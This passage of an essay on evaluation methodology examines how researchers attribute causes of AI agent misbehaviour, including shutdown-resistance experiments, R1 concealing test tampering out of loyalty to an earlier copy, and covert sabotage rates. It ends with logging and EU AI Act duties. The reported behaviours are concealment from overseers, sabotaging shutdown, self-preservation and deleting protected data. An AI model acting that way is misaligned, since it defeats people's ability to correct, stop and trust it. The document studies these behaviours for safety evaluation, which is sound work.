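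The reasoning an agent writes before acting is more useful, because the evaluator can test it like any other part of a run. In one environment, DeepSeek R1 found a note from an earlier copy of itself that had made a test too easy so that nobody could use the model for weapons. R1 then had to report anything suspicious, but it concealed the tampering in 46.9% of runs. In its reasoning, R1 often wrote that it was the same model and so should be consistent with the earlier copy.

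The researchers tested this by attributing the tampering to a human whistleblower with the same motive. Concealment fell to 7.4%, whereas the change should have made little difference if R1 had mainly objected to weapons. R1 expressed doubt about the note at similar rates in both versions (12.2% and 16.6%), which is evidence against the explanation that it trusted a note from itself more. When the researchers had R1 reason again and rejected any sentence that relied on the note's author, concealment fell from 46.9% to 33.0%. Removing these sentences therefore affected the decision, but less than changing the author did.

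Even this result depended on the note's exact wording. The note ended with the hope that the reader would understand, and concealment fell substantially when the researchers deleted that line. An evaluator who reported only that R1 is loyal to its earlier copies would omit that this line helped produce the behavior.

*Model Incrimination*, a later paper from this line of work, relies on agreement between independent experiments because nobody knows the true motive. Agreement counts for less when the methods share a source. Written reasoning, justifications and rankings all come from the same model's words, so agreement among all three is weaker support than agreement between one of them and a well-designed edit.

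### The dispute over shutdown

In Palisade's shutdown experiment, a message after the third maths problem warned that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next one. Clark (2025) summarizes the first results in *Import AI 414*. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, all the Claude, Gemini and Grok models complied. OpenAI's codex-mini resisted in 12 of 100 runs, o3 in 7 and o4-mini in 1.

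In Palisade's larger study, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 were among the models that sometimes resisted shutdown. Schlatter and colleagues were surprised to find that models obeyed the instruction to allow shutdown less often when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. They describe the models as subverting the shutdown to finish the task, and do not attribute the behavior to a drive to survive.

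Google DeepMind's investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro used a stricter measure of compliance than Palisade, which counted only successful sabotage as non-compliance. The DeepMind team counted anything other than an immediate request for the next problem, even if the model only listed some files first. The model complied in 7% of episodes without an instruction to accept the shutdown and in 84% with one, so the remaining 16% were not all sabotage.

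The rewording that raised compliance to 100% put shutdown first and also told the model to keep requesting problems. The team added the second instruction because the model sometimes stopped issuing commands, apparently treating this as the way to accept a shutdown. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from explaining how to comply rather than from changing the model's priorities.

Compliance did not change when the team added a threat of replacement. There were no failures in 1,000 episodes, which puts the failure rate below about 0.4% and rules out a survival drive strong enough to override a clear order, at least in this environment. The result is little evidence about a weaker preference, because the clear order had already left almost no variation for one to affect. Adding the threat to the original version would have been more informative, because compliance there was 84%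 and could have risen or fallen. Palisade ran a test closer to this by warning models that they would never run again. Resistance rose substantially in all the models it tested, although its researchers thought the models probably recognized the situation as fictional.

The reader who objected that a clear order may outweigh the model's reasons for staying on also argued more broadly that developers would have to forbid each unwanted response separately, since a shutdown and many other human actions would get in the way of almost any goal. A member of the team replied that the results fit a narrow tendency to protect the current task, and that adding a general tendency toward self-preservation explained nothing further. The reader answered that the narrow tendency was the worrying one, since a model could rediscover the advantage of staying on each time it received a goal.

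They disagree mostly about what follows from the experiment. The team member thought that if a sentence such as "shutdown takes priority" reliably works, developers can control the worst goals by stating limits in plain language. The reader expected such patches to fail as models learn to pursue longer tasks. Rewording the shutdown instruction can't settle this, because a clear order should work under either view. Researchers could instead state a general rule that doesn't mention shutdown, such as always respecting the user's intent, and check whether it prevents resistance. Another reader suggested training a model to have the competing goal instead of stating it in the prompt.

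The original instruction was fairly clear by human standards. One reader compared it to telling someone taking a quiz to let go of their pen if anybody tries to take it. The DeepMind team replied that an escape room was a better comparison, because the model often wondered whether the shutdown warning was the real puzzle. In the version without an instruction to accept the shutdown, an LLM judge found such thoughts in 33% of the non-compliant episodes. The version with that instruction had fewer non-compliant episodes, but the judge found such thoughts in 89% of them. For Gemini, at least, suspicion of a test is therefore a serious alternative explanation to self-preservation and confusion about priorities.

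A later replication supports the DeepMind team's result. BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited*, a one-week project, tested o4-mini in Palisade's environment with Palisade's measure. The model resisted in about 15 of 100 runs with one of Palisade's prompts and in none of 100 with prompts modeled on DeepMind's. The improvement is therefore unlikely to have come from the stricter measure or some other peculiarity of DeepMind's environment. The wording of the instructions still matters. When the DeepMind team tried Palisade's own clarified instructions, they worked less well than the team's.

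A low rate of misbehavior in one environment also doesn't guarantee a low rate in another. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* reports an experiment in which models faced decisions about their own shutdown, with or without information about a peer. Adding this information raised self-preservation from 1% to 43% in GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% in Gemini 3 Flash. A report that a behavior vanishes after one edit should therefore describe everything that stayed the same.

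On the available evidence, the unfinished task clearly contributes to shutdown resistance, and unclear priorities explain much of the resistance in some models. Palisade's experiments are still good evidence that models can disable a shutdown mechanism despite an instruction to allow shutdown, which is dangerous whatever the motive. Palisade Research's *Help Keep AI Under Human Control* acknowledges that behavioral research mostly produces existence proofs, which show that a model can behave a certain way under certain conditions. The organization plans to vary prompts and environments systematically to find out when and why the behavior occurs.

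### Environments tuned until something goes wrong

Evaluators who adjust an environment until the agent misbehaves, then remove a suspected cause, risk *circular analysis*. Järviniemi and colleagues give the example of a scenario that includes a threat to discontinue the model. If researchers tune it until the model misbehaves and then remove the threat, they should expect less misbehavior even if the model has no tendency toward self-preservation.

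Luck is one reason an edit can seem to change the agent's behavior when it doesn't. Suppose an evaluator runs the agent 10 times in each of 20 versions of the mailbox, and the true deletion rate is 10% in all of them. There is a 77% chance that at least one version will produce three or more deletions. If she picks a version with three, removes an e-mail and runs the agent 10 more times, she should expect about one deletion. The rate seems to fall from 30% to 10%, although the e-mail had no effect. She can avoid this error by discarding the runs that led her to choose the version and comparing new runs with and without the e-mail.

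Even if new runs confirm that the tuned environment has a high rate of misbehavior, that rate may depend on all its details working together. While tuning, the researcher might have added a calendar entry for the handover, a colleague's remark about the new system and a deadline, and kept each one because it worked alongside the replacement e-mail. When she removes the e-mail, the rate may fall because the other details no longer make much sense. Almost any edit to such an environment could lower the rate, so she needs matched placebo edits to measure how much. If rewriting a harmless e-mail lowers it by 20 points, a 25-point fall after removing the threat is weak evidence that the threat itself mattered.

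Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this problem when tuning their scenarios. They tested each modification on randomly chosen models and combinations of factors, and kept it if it raised the average rate of misbehavior. In the mailbox scenario, the evaluator would test each new detail with the replacement e-mail present in some runs and absent in others, and so would be less likely to build the whole environment around the e-mail. This method reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because a detail that increases misbehavior only when the e-mail is present would still raise the average.

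Tuning also distorts comparisons between models. Lynch and colleagues developed their sabotage scenario mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged the experiment covertly in 11 of 20 runs, Kimi K2.6 did so in 1 of 20, and the other ten models never did. The researchers warn that a low rate may only mean they hadn't found the version of the scenario that would affect that model. Opus 4.5 was among the ten, so tuning a scenario against a model doesn't guarantee that it will misbehave.

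The same caution applies to edits that make misbehavior disappear. If researchers reword an instruction until an agent behaves well, the final wording may suit only that agent and that environment. The DeepMind team tested for this by giving the wording they had developed on Gemini to o3 and o4-mini, and neither model tried to avoid shutdown in 500 episodes each. *AI Self Preservation Is Probably Due to Instruction* offers weaker evidence. After reading Gemini 3.0 Pro's reasoning, the researchers added a rule against rationalizing harm to their third and strictest set of instructions. Gemini's rate of harm then dropped significantly, but they had designed the rule for that model.

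A stricter way to test an explanation is to use it to predict the misbehavior rate in conditions nobody has tried. Singh and colleagues propose this for the tampered test, where they could easily change who had tampered with it and why. They measured several combinations for three models and found that the reason for the tampering affected whom DeepSeek v3.2 was more willing to cover for. Even after this work in a simple environment, they said they would have little confidence predicting that model's behavior in a new combination.

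## Choosing a procedure and reporting the result

An evaluator with one bad transcript, several injected changes and a limited budget has to decide which experiment to run first. The choice depends mainly on her question, then on how many changes there are and whether she can restore the environment partway through a run. In this table, n is the number of changes:

| Question | Number of changes | What she must restore | Budget at 100 runs per condition | Procedure |
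|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would removing this change alone help here? | Up to a few dozen | Starting environment | 100 × (n + 1) runs | Remove one at a time |
| Which changes work together? | Up to about five | Starting environment | 100 × 2ⁿ runs | Full factorial |
| Which changes matter in general? | A dozen or more | Starting environment | A fixed total, often thousands of runs | Random assignment and regression |
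| Which few changes are enough to reproduce the failure? | Dozens, if only a few matter | Starting environment | 100 runs per test | ddmin |
| What made this particular run fail? | One or two suspects | A point partway through the run | 200 continuations per suspect | Counterfactual replay with a placebo |
| What should she test first? | Any | Nothing | One request | LLM judge |

If she can't restore even the starting environment, only the judge is left, and its answer remains a hypothesis.

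### What the mailbox would cost

With 100 runs per condition, an observed deletion rate of 76% has a 95% interval of 67% to 83%. That precision costs the following in the mailbox:

| Procedure | Conditions | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| ddmin, favorable order (t = 0.3) | 3 | 300 |
| Full set plus four removals | 5 | 500 |
| ddmin, unfavorable order (t = 0.5) | 10 | 1,000 |
| Full factorial | 16 | 1,600 |

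The ddmin figures leave out 100 runs to confirm that the full set fails and 300 new runs to check a final set of two changes. Including these runs brings the totals to 700 and 1,400. She would have to search again to find the second trigger, whichever search she used.

Assuming 100 runs for every condition also overstates how many runs the factorial design needs, since estimating average effects takes far fewer runs per combination. The full 100 is worthwhile only if she wants to know the rate for each combination separately.

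With 12 changes, removing one at a time would take 1,300 runs and a full factorial 409,600.

### A sensible order

The evaluator starts with the step that takes the least effort, giving an LLM judge the transcript and the list of changes. She asks it to rank the changes as possible causes and to name anything suspicious that isn't on the list, such as a leftover e-mail. She uses the answer only to decide what to test first.

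Next she tests the full set, the clean environment and each single removal, with 100 runs per condition and 600 in all. A good rule is to drop a change only if the 95% interval for the effect of removing it rules out a fall in the misbehavior rate of 15 percentage points or more. This rule keeps the broken tool about 98% of the time and discards the filler about 70% of the time. Dropping every change whose removal has no statistically significant effect would wrongly discard the tool about a third of the time.

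Removing changes one at a time can miss causes when several changes are each enough to produce the failure. An investigator should therefore also test removing all the changes she plans to rule out together. If the failure rate falls, at least one of them matters.

She then tests combinations of the changes that survived the screen. Suppose these are the replacement e-mail, the goal and the tool. If she leaves the filler in place, the screen has already covered four of their eight combinations, so the other four take 400 runs. The total is 1,000 runs, compared with 1,600 for the full factorial. With 12 changes and three survivors, the total would be 1,900, including 100 runs with the nine dropped changes removed together.

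Replay comes last because by then the investigator knows which suspected changes are worth testing and whether she needs to remove two of them together. She should do it earlier if the provider is about to withdraw the model or if the environment won't last.

### What a finding must state

Another team can reproduce a finding, or dispute it, only if the report covers these points:

| Item | Entry for the mailbox |
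|---|---|
| Definition of cause | A change whose removal lowers the deletion rate while the others stay; also any set that produces deletions by itself |
| Outcome check and its error rate | A comparison of the mailbox before and after the run, with its errors on runs that a person has checked |
| Baseline | The deletion rate with no injected changes |
| Every condition tested | All combinations, including abandoned versions of the environment |
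| Run counts and intervals | Deletions, total runs and discarded runs for each condition, with the reason for each discard |
| Replay fidelity | How often unaltered restored runs matched a reference, and on what measure |
| Model version | Exact model, settings, harness and dates of the runs |
| Exact edits | The full text or code before and after each change |
| Decisions made in advance | The main comparison, number of runs and stopping rule, with dated amendments |

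The check's error rate matters because errors shrink the measured effect. Suppose an LLM judge misses 10% of real deletions and flags 5% of harmless runs. True deletion rates of 76% and 40% then appear as 69.6% and 39%, so a 36-point fall looks like 30.6 points. If the error rates are the same in both conditions, the investigator can recover the true difference by dividing the measured one by 1 − 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.85. An edit that changes how the agent writes may also change how often the judge errs, so she should check the judge on a sample from each condition.

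Agreement between two graders doesn't show how often they are wrong, since two graders that pass every item agree perfectly and miss every failure. High agreement can also be mostly chance. Jarmak gives an example in which two graders both pass 85 items out of 100, both fail 5 and disagree on 10. They agree 90% of the time, but graders who passed items at random at the same rates would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44. Rare failures are also hard to measure with random samples. If 2% of items are defective, a sample of 100 contains about two defective items, and missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Evaluators should check extra examples of rare and borderline cases, then weight the results to match how often those cases actually occur.

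Plans sometimes have to change, and readers can judge a change only if they can see it. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp reproduced another team's analysis, they required all six results tables to match exactly. Two didn't, so they relaxed the rule because they thought the analysis used random numbers without a fixed seed. They later found that the seed was fixed, and all six tables matched when they used a supported version of Python. They published the original rule, the amendment and the mistake.

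### A sample finding

Suppose the evaluator follows this order and gets the results below. As before, A is the replacement e-mail, B the goal, C the broken archive tool and D the filler.

| Changes present | Deletions in 100 runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D | 74 | 65% to 82% |
| B, C and D | 41 | 32% to 51% |
| A, C and D | 38 | 29% to 48% |
| A, B and D | 62 | 52% to 71% |
| A, B and C | 77 | 68% to 84% |
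| C and D | 43 | 34% to 53% |
| A and D | 0 | 0% to 4% |
| B and D | 0 | 0% to 4% |
| D alone | 0 | 0% to 4% |
| None | 0 | 0% to 4% |

In the original run, the agent got an error from the archive tool and moved on, then read the replacement e-mail and deleted the message. She restores that run to just before the agent met the e-mail. Her finding could read:

> In this mailbox, the tested model deleted a protected message in 74% of runs with all four changes and in none of 100 runs without them. Swapping the replacement e-mail for a lunch menu of the same length lowered the rate by 33 percentage points (95% interval 19 to 45), and deleting the stated goal lowered it by 36 points (22 to 48). With the archive tool working, the agent deleted the message in 62% of runs that had both the goal and the e-mail, and in none that had only one of them. With the tool broken and both the goal and the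 e-mail absent, it deleted the message in 43% of runs. Repairing only the tool lowered the rate by 12 points, but the interval runs from a 1-point rise to a 24-point fall. Removing the filler had no clear effect (interval from a 15-point rise to a 9-point fall). From the restored point in the original run, the agent deleted the message in 58 of 100 unaltered continuations and in none of 100 with the lunch menu, so the e-mail made deletion much more likely at that point. These tests used one wording of each change and do not establish the agent's motive.

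The two results for the tool are compatible. The tool alone is clearly enough to cause deletions, but the data are not sufficient to determine how much repairing it would help while the goal and the e-mail remain. The finding also doesn't show that the filler is harmless, since the interval includes modest effects in either direction.

### Should every causal claim need an experiment?

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a rule for any claim that an agent behaved as it did because of something in its history. The claim should come with one of two kinds of evidence:

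- **Executed evidence for that run.** The investigator restores the run, removes, replaces or reattributes the suspected item, and lets the agent continue. She repeats this unless she has shown that replay is exact.
- **A validated estimator.** This is a cheaper method, such as an LLM judge, that the investigator has tested on representative cases whose causes experiments have already established. She reports its calibration and uncertainty.

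Without either, readers should treat the attribution as unverified. The rule also requires her to measure replay fidelity in a way that suits the claim. If she says what one run would have done with the same random draws, her unaltered replays must match a reference run exactly. If she compares rates, she must show that restored and reference runs behave alike within a margin she set beforehand. Either way, she should show that her check can detect a bad restore.

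Few researchers seem to work this way. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language models classify 41 papers on agent failures. One model found a single paper that restored a working state partway through a run and continued the same agent, and the other found three. The models read summaries from the two researchers' own reading list, so the counts are only a rough indication. Pakhomov and Nijkamp haven't applied the full rule either.

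An obvious objection is that this takes too much computation. They sketch a study with 288 restored states, eight versions of each history and three repetitions, which comes to 6,912 continuations for one model. They estimate that it could detect differences of about 8 to 10 percentage points, correcting an earlier draft's figure of 4 to 5, which didn't follow from their formula. But a claim about one suspect in one run needs only a few hundred continuations, and a company with thousands of failures can validate a judge once and use it repeatedly. The validation cases have to resemble the real ones, because a method can find most injected errors and still miss most natural ones, as Duan and colleagues' word-based program did.

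Closed models are a more serious difficulty because exact replay may be impossible on a hosted service. The evaluator then has to compare rates, and showing that two rates match takes many runs. If the deletion rate from the restored point is 60%, she would need about 410 continuations from a restored snapshot and 410 from a state rebuilt from the recorded actions to show that their rates are within 10 percentage points of each other. For a margin of 5 points, she would need about 1,640 of each. This check could cost several times as much as the experiment it supports. A reasonable compromise is to test the environment's restore with a fixed script, which needs no model calls, and use the model runs for the altered and placebo continuations. She should then report that she tested the restore only with the script.

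Some environments can't be restored. Nobody can rerun the agent on Summer Yue's inbox as it was before the deletions, so under this rule her explanation, that compaction lost her instruction, stays unverified even if it is right. That label seems correct, and it needn't stop anyone from publishing the explanation. An investigator could build a large artificial inbox and test whether compaction makes the same agent lose such instructions. A positive result would show that the explanation is possible, but not that it is what happened in Yue's case.

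### Records for later investigators

Many of these difficulties arise because nobody saved the right information during the run. Mahale lists 12 things that a company would have to record so that someone could later work out which part of an agent caused a decision. They form three levels, each building on the one before:

| Level | What the record contains |
|---|---|
| Reconstruct the run | The identity and order of every step; its type; its inputs and outputs; and a fixed rule for deciding the outcome, with no model call in it |
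| Replay it with a change | The source of each random draw; the probabilities the model sampled from; the model and serving software; whether each tool has side effects; and any outside data the agent read, with the time |
| Defend the result | Retention for as long as the system's technical documentation; one party responsible for the whole record, or a shared key that joins its parts; and the direction of every effect, with the rate of undefined cases |

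Mahale considers the source of each random draw the most important item to adopt early, because including it takes no extra effort at the design stage and nobody can add it afterward. The draw should depend only on the run, the step and the repetition number. Recording the source also helps investigators tell whether a measured effect of zero means that a step did nothing. The sampling probabilities take the most resources to record, and attribution is still possible without them, though estimates are less precise.

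The label for side effects matters for safety because a replay must not send a real payment or e-mail again. The record should note each time the software blocks a tool with side effects, since readers otherwise can't tell that the results leave those cases out.

The list is demanding. Customers of hosted models usually can't control the random draws or obtain all the probabilities, so they can't do a full replay. The ban on model calls in the outcome rule would also exclude every evaluation that relies on an LLM judge. Mahale bans them because the judge's randomness would mix with the effect being measured, but where no simple rule exists, measuring the judge's error rate is more practical. No company has tried to follow the specification, and its cost estimates come from reasoning, not measurement.

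*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues for recording the human side as well, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight, which a log of tool calls may not reveal.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Mahale wrote the specification with the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, in mind. The Act has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk explains that the Act's definitions of AI systems and models cover them. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those used in sensitive areas such as employment and law enforcement (Annex III) and those built into regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I). An ordinary mailbox assistant would probably not be high-risk.

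The official text supports Mahale's reading of the logging duty. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release and monitor its operation. The article sets minimum log contents, such as the time of each use and the database searched, only for remote biometric identification. It does not require a company to record enough to replay a run or work out which component caused a decision.

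Mahale also describes the right to an explanation accurately. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* gives this right to people who are significantly affected by a decision based on a system listed in Annex III and who believe the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Critical infrastructure, one of the listed areas, is exempt. The organization using the system must explain the system's role in the decision and "the main elements of the decision taken", but it doesn't have to explain which internal step produced the output.

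The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the logging duty to December 2, 2027, for systems in Annex III and to August 2, 2028, for those in Annex I. It did not postpone the right to an explanation, which applies from August 2, 2026, the general starting date in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. Mahale concludes that for 16 months people have a right to an explanation while nobody has a duty to keep the records that could support one.

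That overstates the right's present force. The delay also covers the rules that classify systems as high-risk. The Commission told member states, in a presentation included in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), that no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply. So Article 86 may already apply, but it has no practical effect yet. The presentation concerned the proposal and doesn't bind a court, but the final law postponed the same classification rules. The same reasoning applies to the duty to investigate the causes of serious incidents, which Mahale also describes as in force.

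When the duties start in December 2027, they will apply to high-risk systems already on the market only if the design of those systems later changes significantly. One unit sold before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed significantly.

Even then, the logs may be gone. Mahale notes that companies must keep technical documentation for ten years but logs for as little as six months. The Commission's request for a technical standard on logging doesn't specify any log contents beyond those in Article 12. European standards bodies have drafted the standard, and public consultation on it ended on August 20, 2026, but Mahale could not establish what the draft requires.
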